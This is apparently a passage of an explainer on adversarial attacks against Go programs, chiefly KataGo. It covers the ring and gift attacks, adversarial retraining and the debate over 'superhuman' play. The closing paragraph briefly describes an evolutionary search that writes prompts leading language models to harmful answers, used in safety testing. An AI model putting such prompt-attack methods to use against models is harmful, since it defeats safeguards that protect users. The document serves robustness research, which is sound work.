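*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that alternated convolutional and transformer blocks, and the mixed network gave better results. Each network had ten blocks, and three of those in the mixed network were transformer blocks. Both networks learned from a million games between human players ranked 7 to 9 dan on Tygem, an online Go platform, instead of from self-play.

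The researchers took 24 of the original attacker's games against KataGo and had each network predict who would own the stones in the ring at the end, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and 4 for a completely confident wrong one, was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed network.

A network that always answered 0, favouring neither player, would score 1, so the mixed network did no better on average. It may have been unsure about most of the rings, or right about roughly three-quarters of them and confidently wrong about the rest.

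Ju and colleagues then had both networks play the attacker from 24 openings taken from those games, each with a ring already on the board. Each network played 30 games from each opening. The attacker beat the convolutional network in 70.44 per cent of games and the mixed one in 23.91 per cent.

The improvement is large, but the attacker hadn't trained against either network, and an attacker's first results can be misleading. The same attacker beat the pure transformer in only 2.5 per cent of games at first, but won 78 per cent after retraining. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the transformer's games started from an empty board. The 720 games also came from only 24 openings, so they provide less evidence than 720 unrelated games would. Tseng and colleagues describe the mixed network as more robust but still vulnerable.

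The mixed network also did better on ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones across the board. Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict whether the stones could escape. The prediction was right 80.01 per cent of the time with the mixed network and 59.15 per cent with the convolutional one. The mixed network seems to hold more information about distant parts of the board, which probably helps it judge rings too.

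It was also the stronger player, winning 60.9 per cent of its games against four older KataGo networks, compared with 53.6 per cent for the convolutional network. Some of its success against the attacker may therefore have come from playing better in general.

### Too few rings in training

Since convolution is apparently not the root cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely one. In self-play, a program's opponent has the same blind spots. If both sides rate a ring as safe, the attacker may not try to capture it, and the defender has no reason to protect it. The ring then survives, and the result of the game reinforces the mistake.

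Rings are also rare. Wu estimates that large rings which aren't already safe for other reasons occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. In professional play, he writes, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. By his estimate, KataGo's 57 million self-play games would have included fewer than 57,000 such rings. Learning to judge them correctly would therefore have improved the network's predictions in fewer than one game in a thousand.

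More training of the same kind doesn't seem to help. Tseng and colleagues tested their transformer and their small convolutional program at different stages of training. As each program became stronger, it lost more often to the original attacker. The transformer's weakness appeared early and showed no sign of fading. When the researchers switched to a larger network with random weights, the attacker's win rate dropped, but it soon rose again as the new network learned from the smaller one's games.

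This doesn't necessarily mean that the programs' judgement of rings got worse. As with KataGo's early networks, needless defensive moves may have saved the weaker versions by accident.

The networks tested by Ju and colleagues had learned from human games rather than self-play, yet the convolutional one still lost most of its games from the ring positions. Self-play therefore doesn't seem to be necessary for the weakness. Large rings are rare in human games too, so their scarcity could explain the weakness whether a program learns from self-play or from human games. The evidence is limited because these networks were small and may have handled other large fights badly as well.

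A change Wu made to KataGo's training supports this more directly. After a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games began from positions with rings, its evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. The program could evidently learn about rings given enough examples. But Wu noticed that some kinds of ring were harder for it to learn than others, and later attackers still found rings it misjudged.

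## Attempts to repair the weakness

A programmer could stop the passing trick by writing a rule against passing too early. Nobody has found a comparable rule for rings. Such a rule would have to recognise when a ring is about to become indefensible, which is the judgement the network gets wrong. Wu therefore changed the games that KataGo learned from. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a program trains on the attacks or positions that defeat it.

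### Self-play from ring positions

From December 2022, the KataGo project started 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the trained attacker's strategy. Online players found more kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, and the project added positions with these rings, raising the share to a few tenths of a per cent.

Only a small share of the training games started with a ring already on the board, but by Wu's estimate, rings that matter arise naturally in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. Even the first batch therefore nearly doubled the number of games with such rings. A larger share would have left fewer games for learning ordinary Go.

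The repair worked well against the attacker that had prompted it. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the May 2023 network won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the original attacker without search, whereas the 2022 network had lost every such game. With 32 visits per move, the May 2023 network won all 50 games, though with a sample that small the attacker's true win rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent.

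KataGo first learned to evaluate positions in the last few moves before a capture. In RobertJasiek's forum thread, Wu wrote that the learning had to "propagate backward" from there. For example, once a network correctly evaluates a ring four moves before its capture, a search starting eight moves before the capture can reach those positions and get accurate estimates. The next network learns from that search and detects the danger a little earlier. Each step takes at least one new network.

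### Retrained attackers

Wang and colleagues trained the original attacker further against the May 2023 network. The attacker then won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5 per cent of 40 games at 100,000 visits. Because the second figure comes from only 40 games, the true rate could be anywhere from 7 to 33 per cent.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise on the December 2023 and May 2024 networks, which had received over twice as much training on rings. They trained the May 2023 attacker further against the December network, and the attacker won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. FAR AI describes one game at 65,536 visits in which the attacker had staked out its inside group by move 65 and the program had loosely surrounded that group by move 98. The program had its last chance to save the ring at move 210, and the attacker captured the ring at move 217.

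In February 2024 KataGo's developers added positions from this attacker to the training. The researchers then trained another attacker, which beat the May 2024 network in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The new attacker led KataGo to form a larger, oblong ring. In one of these games, KataGo completed its ring at move 198, which made the ring's capture unavoidable, and the attacker captured it 35 moves later. The attacker had connected some of its surrounding stones to give them more liberties, so KataGo had to read further ahead to detect the danger in time.

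| KataGo network | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | original | no search | 118 of 2,000 games |
| May 2023 | original | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
| May 2023 | retrained | 4,096 | 47% of 400 games |
| May 2023 | retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% of 40 games |
| December 2023 | retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | retrained again | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | large-ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |

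At 65,536 visits the newer network lost twice as often as the older one. But the two networks faced different attackers, and an attacker's win rate depends on how well its training went as well as on how well the target resists. The result therefore doesn't mean that more training on rings had made KataGo worse.

Visit counts matter just as much. In their introduction, Tseng and colleagues report that retrained attackers won 92 per cent of games against KataGo's own repair and 90 per cent against a heavier one described below. They don't say there how many visits the targets used, so these figures can't be compared with those in the table.

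### The gift attack

Every attacker so far had started from one that already relied on rings, so it was likely to find another ring. To encourage a different kind of attack, Tseng and colleagues took an early version of the original attacker, which could beat the 2022 network without search but did not yet use the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network.

The attacker learned the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. It won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, after training with about 6 per cent as much computation as KataGo.

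The attack depends on superko, the rule against repeating an earlier position. In an example position, three points lie in a row. Black, the attacker, has stones on all the neighboring points outside the row for points 1 and 2, and White, the target, has stones on all those for point 3. White also has a stone on point 2.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, White to move | empty | White | empty |
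| White plays point 1 | White | White | empty |
| Black plays point 3 and captures both stones | empty | empty | Black |
| White wants to play point 2 and capture one stone | empty | White | empty |

The last row matches the first, so the rule forbids White's recapture. Black can then play point 2, which connects the stone on point 3 and leaves an eye at point 1. If Black's group has another eye elsewhere, it lives, though it would have died without White's gift.

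Some rule sets forbid repeating a board position only if the same player is to move both times. They would allow White to recapture here, because White was to move at the start and Black would be to move at the end. But White would still gain nothing, with the same board and Black to move, so the gift is pointless under either version of the rule.

White can escape by first making a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer. The threat and the reply change the board, so the recapture no longer repeats an earlier position. The attack therefore works best when the attacker's groups are exposed to few such threats.

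FAR AI describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. The attacker later placed stones inside KataGo's territory, where correct play would have captured them. KataGo first offered two stones for capture at move 206, when this did no harm, and kept making such offers. At move 263 the attacker formed an eye at the top of the board, after which another offer there would save the attacker's whole group. KataGo made that offer at move 344. It still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

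KataGo failed to avoid this even though it had trained with superko rules and its network's input marks any move those rules forbid. The mark appears only once the recapture is illegal, two moves after the mistake.

Wu examined the network's raw outputs and found that its predictions for these positions didn't change with the version of superko. He explained that the same shape is fairly common in ordinary games, where the moves usually come in a different order and the rule makes no difference. He guessed that the network had learned to treat the shape as harmless and had not learned the rare exception.

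Extra search corrects this mistake more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring, because the mistake shows up within two or three moves. The attack worked poorly at high visit counts, but it is still a weakness at 512 visits, where KataGo is already superhuman in ordinary play. KataGo would not have learned to avoid the mistake from positions with rings.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had to wait for someone to find a new attack before they could train against it. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate both steps by repeatedly training a target and an attacker against each other, a method they call iterated adversarial training.

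The researchers began with the 2022 network as the target and the original attacker as its opponent. In each round, the target trained first. It played 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. When its win rate stopped rising, the researchers froze it and trained the attacker against it. The attacker's training ended when it won most of its games at a chosen number of visits or used up its computing budget. They completed nine rounds.

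The share of games the target played against an attacker was more than 200 times the share that KataGo had initially started from ring positions. The method also needs no Go expert to write positions by hand. But the target learns less from each game, because it starts from an empty board instead of a ring position.

The targets quickly learned to win over 95 per cent of games against the latest attacker at 256 visits. They rarely reached 100 per cent, even though the attackers played weakly apart from one effective trick. The targets also stayed vulnerable at very low visit counts.

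With at least 16 visits, each target could usually beat the latest attacker and all the earlier ones. The researchers attribute this lasting resistance to the target's training data, which still contained games from every previous round.

However, the attackers kept finding new ways to win. The final attacker beat the final target in 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, and its entire training used 26 per cent as much computation as the target's.

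Three earlier attackers, from rounds five, six and eight, did relatively poorly against the targets they trained on. The final attacker beat those targets, even when the targets searched deeply, so the researchers attributed the earlier results to the attackers getting stuck in training rather than to better defence.

All the attackers used rings, but they varied the ring's size and position, the stones around it and, above all, the group inside it. The final attacker preferred a very small inside group. Human players would find these differences subtle and defend against each version in much the same way, but the targeted programs had to learn each one separately.

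The researchers also trained a new attacker against the final target only. They started it from the same early version that had led to the gift attack, so it had never played against the targets from the first eight rounds. It still went back to using rings. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, the attacker first leads the target to form bamboo joints, which then become part of a large ring. A bamboo joint, normally an efficient shape, is two pairs of stones with two empty points between them. If the opponent plays on one of those points, the owner connects the pairs by playing on the other.

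This attacker used less than 5 per cent as much computation as the target's training, and it won 81 per cent of games when the target searched 512 visits. When the target searched 4,096 visits, the attacker won only 4 per cent, and more training didn't help. Another attacker, which started from the finished original attacker, learned a different ring attack and also failed at high visit counts.

The attacker from the ninth round won ten times as often as the attackers in these two tests, even though the target used 16 times as many visits. The two tests alone would have made the final target seem nearly safe at 4,096 visits.

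### Can training cover every ring?

Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the targets to resist them. The final attacker's total computation was still only 26 per cent of the target's, because most of the target's total went into the original training of the 2022 network.

Tseng and colleagues see some hope for a defence, because any fixed attack is easy to block and the target kept its defences against old attacks while learning new ones. Training against a large enough collection of attacks might therefore leave no new ones for an attacker to find.

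The repairs have already made KataGo harder to beat when it searches deeply. The original attacker won 82 per cent of its games against the 2022 network at one million visits. Attackers trained against KataGo's repaired networks, or against the target from the nine rounds, won at most 56 per cent at 65,536 visits, even though a network should be easier to beat when it searches less.

The results are less encouraging at 512 visits. After nine rounds of defence, the separately trained attacker needed 500 GPU-days to win more than 60 per cent of games at 256 visits. It learned to exploit the target sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit the unrepaired network. It started from an attacker that could already beat KataGo without search, but the comparison includes the computing time for that earlier training.

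Tseng and colleagues also said that a robust program shouldn't lose games through blunders a human wouldn't make, a standard that doesn't depend on how much computing is used. None of the repaired programs met it.

Whether more training could eventually succeed depends on how many different situations the network has to train on, and Wu thinks there are too many. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, published by April 2026, he points out that capturing races vary in their liberties, eyes and kos, and can involve three or four groups at once.

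A rough count gives 19,683 combinations, before considering shared liberties or kos. It assumes that a ring can be small, medium or large, can have no eye, a small eye or a big eye, and can surround a group that is alive, dead or unsettled, which makes 27 combinations. It also assumes that the ring, the inside group and the weakest surrounding group can each have any of nine liberty counts, which multiplies the total by 729. A network doesn't need an example of each combination, because it can generalise from similar cases, but the nine rounds suggest that it generalises poorly between different rings.

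A network that has learned to count a ring's liberties correctly could still misjudge its eyes. Wu mentions a rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. The rule usually works, but it fails for rings that live with two false-looking eyes.

Wu has also seen that targeted training works but can take a lot of effort for a single unusual position. Problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s, is a whole-board capturing race that players have studied for centuries. Wu calls bots trained only on normal play "basically hopeless" at it. He trained a version of KataGo on games that all started from this position, and within a week it found promising moves that he hadn't seen in earlier analysis. Volunteers then continued the training for months.

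Humans seem to need far fewer examples. Wu says people can be confused by rings at first but usually understand the idea soon after someone explains it. They can then apply it to a ring of any size, which the repaired networks failed to do.

On this evidence, adding more examples makes attacks harder to find but does not remove the underlying error. Nobody yet knows whether a much larger collection would also fail, because the largest published attempt stopped after nine rounds and used only one line of attackers.

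### Repairs that nobody has tested

Tseng and colleagues propose finding attacks with less computation, so that a program could train against many more of them. One possibility is latent adversarial training, in which the attacker alters the numbers inside the target's network instead of searching for a sequence of moves that would produce the same mistake. This could save a great deal of playing time. In Go, though, some of those altered states might not correspond to any real position, and training the target to defend against them could be wasted effort.

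Another suggested repair is to have a program learn from a population of opponents. In policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the program repeatedly trains a new strategy to beat a mixture of the existing ones and adds it to the population. But PSRO still relies on training to find each new strategy, and such training can miss a weakness, as it did when attackers got stuck during the nine rounds.

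Other methods aim directly at an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. DeepNash, a DeepMind program, used such a method to approximate an equilibrium in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a far larger game tree than Go's. An exact equilibrium in Go would have no exploitable weakness, with rings or anything else, but an approximate one could still have weaknesses in positions that seldom came up in training.

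A program could also update itself while people are trying to exploit it, unlike the frozen programs targeted in the published attacks. If it learned from its losses, a trick might stop working after a few games, since known attacks are easy to block. The attacker could look for a new one, but the program would keep changing during the search. However, a program that learns from its opponents might also pick up bad habits from them.

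In October 2025, KataGo version 1.16.4 introduced a related but limited feature, an experimental cache, according to the release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026). If a user steps forward through a variation until KataGo finds a good move it had missed, and then steps back, the cache makes KataGo far more likely to find that move from the earlier position. This should help someone reviewing a lost ring, but the cache is off by default, doesn't change the network, and works only after the user has led KataGo to the missed move.

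### KataGo since 2024

The last known test of a newly trained attacker against a KataGo network was in the summer of 2024, when the researchers beat the May 2024 network. That network was the strongest of its size, but KataGo was already introducing a larger type. The KataGo project announced the first of these on its training website on 2 May 2024 and expected the series to be by far the strongest yet at equal visits.

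By April 2026, volunteers had contributed 93.4 million training games to the current run, including about 314,000 in the previous week. If 0.3 per cent of games still started from ring positions, that would be more than 900 a week, but the website's updates don't include the current share. In March and April 2026, the website announced two strong new networks from outside contributors, and the project had begun using the April one for self-play.

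The release notes from August 2024 to May 2026 don't mention rings or trained attackers. The repair may have continued anyway, because it consists of extra training positions and needs no change to the software.

KataGo's move to transformers in the summer of 2026 is a bigger change. In its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the game-analysis service AI Sensei promises "fewer misreads in complicated fights" with the new network, but it gives no figures and doesn't mention rings.

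Wu's interview is the best available source on KataGo's current state, although it gives no win rates. He says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he calls the problem "still unsolved" as fundamental research, and expects the network will still misjudge some large rings with the right combination of features.

In August 2026, Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles, said in a livestream that people could now beat the strongest Go programs by pretending to be hopeless players, according to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026). He said that they make chaotic moves, the program follows along, and they can win even after giving it nine handicap stones. He also said that researchers had first found the method by setting a very weak program against a strong one.

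This sounds like the cyclic attack, and the nine stones match Pelrine's handicap game from the first series. Ke may have been describing those older results. The report doesn't name a current program or its settings and includes no game record, so his remarks can't show whether the attack still works on 2026 networks.

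## What the defeats mean for the claim of superhuman play

By every estimate, KataGo's repaired networks are stronger than any professional in a normal game when they search deeply. They still lose to trained attackers that otherwise play badly. Whether they count as superhuman depends on whether the word refers to strength in normal games or against every opponent.

### Three meanings of the word

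Someone who calls a Go program superhuman may mean that it beats the best humans in ordinary play, that it never loses through a mistake a human would avoid, or that nobody can beat it.

The evidence supports the claim that the programs are superhuman in ordinary play, since even ELF OpenGo, which is weaker than KataGo, won all its games against top professionals. Pelrine's wins don't contradict this, because he would presumably lose almost every game he played normally. But if most tournament players learned to encircle a ring, the programs' ordinary opponents would know the trick, and the programs' results would depend on how well the repairs worked.

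To define the claim about mistakes, Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if, roughly, its worst play is better than a human's average play. To test this, they imagine an all-knowing observer who chooses when in a game a human takes over from the program. If the human would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result than the program would alone, the program isn't human-robust.

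The observer picks the moments because a human who had to find them unaided would need to foresee the program's failures. The human isn't shown how the game would have continued, so they can't use hindsight. "Consistently" rules out lucky guesses, and "intentionally" rules out a beginner who wastes a move capturing dead stones and happens to remove the ones the attacker needed later, as KataGo's weakest networks sometimes saved a ring by accident.

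The definition of superhuman play can use any level of human skill, from amateur to world champion, but it has to specify the opponents. Otherwise, someone could invent an opponent that beats the program but resigns whenever it detects a human, and no program would count as superhuman.

Tseng and colleagues examine example positions and conclude that an amateur would avoid KataGo's loss virtually every time. In the ring positions, the amateur could capture the inside group first, because it has few liberties and no defence. Against the gift attack, the amateur would connect the stones instead of offering two of them. In another example, the final target of the nine training rounds fills its own last liberty when it could make many captures instead. Having amateurs take over at such moments would test this more directly, but the original attacker's poor results against weak human players support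 the same conclusion.

Nobody should have expected Go programs to be unbeatable, although Lee Sedol had described them that way. Go is too complex for perfect play, so Wang and colleagues knew before they started that KataGo had weaknesses. They thought these might be very hard to find, because self-play tends to discover the easy ones and train the program to avoid them. The surprise was that a small network found one and that a person could then exploit it.

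### How exploitable the programs are

Exploitability puts a number on how far a program is from unbeatable. For a fixed program π, it is

max P(σ beats π) − v,

where the maximum is over every possible opponent σ, and v is the fair value of the game, meaning the opponent's expected result if both sides play perfectly.

The half point in komi rules out a draw in Go, so one colour wins with perfect play, though nobody knows which. The fair value v is 1 for that colour and 0 for the other. If the opponent takes each colour equally often, v averages 0.5, and no program can have an exploitability above 0.5.

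The original attacker won 97.3 per cent of its 1,000 games against the 2022 KataGo network at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues tested it as both Black and White. If the games were split evenly between the colours, perfect play by both sides would have given the attacker half the wins, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.973 − 0.5, or 0.473. If the attacker had always played the colour that wins with perfect play, perfect play by both sides would have given it every win, and its results would not show that KataGo was exploitable. If it had always played the other colour, the same win rate would show an exploitability of at least 0.973.

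The same calculation gives lower bounds for other programs, again assuming an even split:

| Target program | Visits per move | Best attacker's win rate | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 KataGo network | 4,096 | 97.3% | at least 0.473 |
| 2022 KataGo network | 10 million | 72% | at least 0.22 |
| May 2024 KataGo network | 4,096 | 75% | at least 0.25 |
| May 2024 KataGo network | 65,536 | 56% | at least 0.06 |
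| Vision-transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | at least 0.28 |
| Final target of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | no useful bound |

These figures measure how well the attackers have done so far, not how close each program is to perfect play. A perfect opponent would probably win nearly every game against each program, so every true value would be near 0.5.

The last row also shows a limit of measuring exploitability by win rate. An exact copy of the target would win half of their games, so a 42 per cent win rate is not by itself evidence that the target is exploitable. It is still a sign of a weakness in the target if the winner plays like a beginner against everyone else.

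### A circle of results

Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of sign from the start. A faster training method could in principle produce a program that beats KataGo by playing better Go, and they would have hesitated to call that an attack. They wanted a non-transitive result, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats an ordinary player, and the ordinary player beats the attacker. Their attacker met this condition, since even a novice could beat it.

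Tony Wang, the Go novice on the team, used the same reasoning in the online discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. A reader had argued that the weakness was mostly KataGo's, because the attacker won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Wang replied that a player who won 3.5 per cent of games against the top-rated human, then rated 3,828, would be rated about 3,245 and rank in the world's top 250. Both programs are at least as strong as that human, so the attacker should be at least as strong as a top professional. Yet it loses to Wang, who called himself a weak amateur. The reader withdrew the objection.

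If ratings worked for the attacker, it would deserve a rating of 3,245. That is absurd, so ratings don't work for this player. The attacker won only five of its 142 games against ELF OpenGo, which is a small sample, and its true win rate could be as low as 1.2 per cent. Even that rate would imply a rating of about 3,050, close to the world's top 500. If the calculation uses ELF OpenGo's own estimated rating of 4,395 instead of the top human's, the attacker's rating is about 3,820, almost level with the best player in the world.

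The experiments by Tseng and colleagues contain another circle, this time with no humans in it:

- The original attacker beats the 2022 KataGo network in 97.3 per cent of games, which is worth about 620 Elo points.
- The 2022 network beats the final target of the nine rounds in 66 per cent of games when both use 4,096 visits, worth about 115 points.
- The final target loses only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it trained against, including the original one. A win rate of 95 per cent would be worth about 510 points.

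Under the Elo formula, the three gaps have to add up to zero, because a player can't be stronger than itself. They add up to about 1,245, so no set of ratings can reproduce all three results, even roughly. If each player in the circle beat the next 97 times in 100, the best-fitting ratings would all be equal and would predict an even game for every pair.

The second gap also suggests that the nine rounds made the target somewhat weaker in ordinary play. But they made it almost immune to the original attacker, and a single rating can't show both changes.

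KataGo's estimated strength in human terms depends on a chain of comparisons that assumes transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C. The defeats violate that assumption, but the chain still has value because it compares players who were simply trying to play well, and Elo ratings usually predict results between such players reasonably well. KataGo's rating is therefore a fair guide to how it would do against a professional who has never heard of the ring attack, but not to how it would do against Pelrine, who knows how to use it.

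### What self-play promises

The weakness seems to conflict with a mathematical result. Under ideal conditions, self-play leads to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy. Self-play also trains a program against an opponent that is always trying to beat it, so one might hope that self-play alone would make the program robust.

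Fictitious play, an idealised form of self-play from 1951, shows how this works. At each step, each player chooses the best response to the opponent's average play so far. In rock-paper-scissors, the players keep switching between moves, but their averages approach a third of each, which nobody can exploit.

Plain self-play is simpler than fictitious play because it responds to the opponent's latest strategy instead of the average. In rock-paper-scissors, it keeps cycling from rock to paper to scissors. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) measured the exploitability of both methods, which is the total that the players could gain by switching to a best response. After 5,000 steps of rock-paper-scissors, plain self-play scored 1.999, where 2 is the worst possible, and fictitious play scored 0.025. The average strategy from plain self-play can be sound even while the latest one keeps cycling, but people who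 train neural networks normally keep the last version of the network, not an average of every version.

KataGo's training also departs from the ideal by adjusting a network towards the results of a limited search, using a sample of recent games, rather than calculating best responses. The theory assumes that a player will find out how to exploit an opponent's mistake, but this didn't happen with rings in KataGo's self-play.

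Go also differs from rock-paper-scissors in a way that should make KataGo easier to defend. A predictable rock-paper-scissors player will lose to an opponent who notices the pattern, but in Go both players see the whole board, so a perfect player could always make the same move in a given position and still be unexploitable. KataGo could therefore be safe from the ring attack without randomising its play, provided it evaluated rings correctly.

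A reader of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* imagined how a network that can't recognise rings in general might keep losing to them. After losing to a ring in the top left corner, it would learn to avoid rings there. The attacker would then move to the top right, and the network would learn to avoid rings in that corner but lose its defence in the first, and so on around the board. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, by contrast, the target network kept its old defences but lost to new variations of the attack.

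### Do circles disappear at the top?

According to Wang and colleagues, Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real-world games such as Go become more transitive as players improve. If so, self-play might cycle between strategies early in training, but results involving a program as strong as KataGo should mostly follow a single order of strength. Wang and colleagues regard their attacker as evidence against this claim.

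The circle, in which each player beats the next, is evidence against the conclusion about KataGo because it includes both a beginner and one of the strongest Go programs. It is weaker evidence against the general claim. The attacker is a poor player by ordinary standards, so the circle doesn't show that the best players beat each other in circles. A perfect player could not be in such a circle, because it would win at least half its games against anyone if colours were shared equally. Circles must therefore disappear at some level of skill that KataGo evidently hasn't reached.

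Savcı's experiments suggest that the game itself also matters. He trained small networks on four board games, without any search, then froze each network and trained a new opponent to beat it. He compared plain self-play with methods that pull the network back towards its own earlier versions, either a running average of them or a snapshot that the method replaces from time to time. DeepNash, the Stratego program, used the snapshot version. These are the new opponents' win rates, where a lower figure means a network that is harder to exploit:

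| Game | Against plain self-play | Against the better of the two alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 43% |
| Hex, 11 by 11 | 93% | 89% |

Animal Shogi, a miniature Japanese chess played on a 3-by-4 board, was the only game in which plain self-play was hardest to exploit. In checks separate from the final test, the new opponents' win rate fell from 52 to 35 to 28 per cent as self-play training went on. The plain network also won 59 and 67 per cent of its games against the two alternatives. Savcı concludes that self-play doesn't go in circles in this game, so pulling the network back only slows it down.

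So plain self-play doesn't always produce an easily exploited player. But the new opponents trained for 400 rounds, compared with 1,000 for the networks they attacked, and a win rate of 25 per cent doesn't rule out a weakness that takes longer to find. KataGo would also have looked safe at high visit counts if the researchers had stopped after the passing trick. The study has a single author and used small networks, and in Hex all the networks were so easy to beat that comparing them shows very little. The study gives some reason to try such methods in Go, but it doesn't estimate how well they would work.

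### The dispute over the word

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* at first said that Go had been "unsolved". Readers objected that a game is solved only when people know the result of perfect play, which they have never known for full-sized Go. The piece was then retitled to make its present claim, that if strong human players can beat the strongest programs, the programs aren't superhuman.

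Another reader replied that KataGo is strongly superhuman "unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness". The two agree on the game results, but the author takes "superhuman" to mean that humans can't win, while the reader takes it to mean that they normally don't. The reader's definition is more useful in practice because it describes what a player who doesn't know the trick should expect. The author's title is a better warning to someone who relies on a program whose opponents have time to prepare.

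The author also answered the reader who had compared Pelrine's preparation to querying a simulated Magnus Carlsen, arguing that nobody could memorise all the winning lines such a search might produce. The computer has to supply something short enough to remember and general enough to use in many positions, and when a human coach does that, players call it a strategy. But the author accepted that if the computer found two odd opening moves that would give Carlsen a stroke, playing them wouldn't count as beating him at chess.

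The ring attack is much closer to a strategy than to a magic word, since Pelrine had to adapt it to each position and each program. But the author doubted that Carlsen has any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit, and the original attacker is such a player. The defeats therefore differ from a chess player's computer-assisted opening preparation.

The programs were also at a disadvantage to human champions because each was frozen and couldn't learn from a loss. Wang and colleagues chose this set-up because developers commonly release a trained model and leave it unchanged. Being frozen also can't explain why KataGo kept misjudging rings after more than a year of training on them.

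Nobody knows how a human champion would do under the same conditions. An attacker would need about a million practice games against a copy of the champion that forgot every game, and might well find weaknesses that no human opponent has ever found. The comparison of KataGo with humans is therefore incomplete. The definition by Tseng and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares the program's decision with a human's in the same position and doesn't require the human to be unexploitable.

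### What people infer about other AI systems

The explainer's main interest is how programs learn concepts. Its author had been certain that a program as strong as KataGo would have soundly learned liberties and living groups, which are among the first ideas a Go player learns. The author counts KataGo's failure as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that different learners studying the same world will tend to arrive at the same basic concepts.

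Wu's theory of liberty counting may explain the failure. A running total that can count the same liberty twice needs less memory than a correct count, and the two almost always agree in normal play. A network could easily learn the running total, and the error would not be visible until somebody built a ring of stones.

The author thought one or two such errors, which extra training could remove, would not be very serious, but a "huge field of miscalibrations" would be very worrying. The results of the later repairs fit the second case better.

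Wang and colleagues conclude that KataGo's strength in ordinary games didn't make it reliable in its worst ones. They expect the same of other systems, so developers would have to work on reliability separately. They warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could have dire consequences. A reader of the explainer was more cheerful, pointing out that researchers had used one AI to find a fault in another so that someone could fix it.

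Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been an easy place to build a robust program. Go programs are far stronger than humans, which was not generally true of image classifiers or language models at the time. An opponent can only make legal moves, which limits the ways to attack. A Go program trains to beat opponents from the beginning, so playing well and resisting attack should not be competing goals. The researchers were also defending against a clearly defined type of attack, which they could explain to a novice. They reason that if three kinds of repair fail even in Go, robustness will be harder to achieve in more open-ended settings.

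The argument has force, but Go also puts programs at a disadvantage in some ways. A single mistake about a large group can lose a game that a program has played almost perfectly for 200 moves, whereas many other tasks allow time to recover. The opponent is always trying to make the program fail, while people may rarely try to do that to a system that sorts photographs. The attackers could also practise for as long as they liked against an exact copy of the target. Limiting access to a system and watching for repeated probing would make an attack harder but not impossible, since the original attacker sometimes beat programs it had never trained against.

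The evidence also comes from a narrow range of programs. KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the vision-transformer program all learned by some version of AlphaZero's method, so their failures aren't independent. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they call for tests in other games. They also point to counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that aims more directly at an equilibrium. A program that used it beat professional poker players. The Go results are weak evidence about programs trained that way.

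The general approach also works outside Go. In 2020 Adam Gleave and others, several of whom later worked on the Go attack, trained attackers against programs that controlled simulated humanoid robots. The attackers could often win by provoking small changes in the target's movements. Those targets performed below human level, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill. The attack on KataGo showed that a program can be very strong in ordinary play and still have this kind of weakness.

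In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) looked for faults in TiZero, a program trained to play a football video game. His method divided the pitch into 160 areas by the position of the ball, repeatedly altered starting situations in them, and kept those in which TiZero did worst compared with another program playing from the same situation. The failures it found were varied, and some involved the offside rule. Samvelyan set up these situations, much as Lan and colleagues made positions by adding stones to a Go board. They show that a trained program misjudges certain situations, but not that an opponent could bring them about from the kick-off.

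He also used an evolutionary search to write prompts that lead language models to produce harmful or otherwise undesirable answers, and the technique helped to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. This supports the view that automated attacks can find faults in very different systems, but the faults may not be of the same kind. A prompt may get a model to break its rules without the model misunderstanding anything, whereas KataGo loses because it misjudges its ring as safe.
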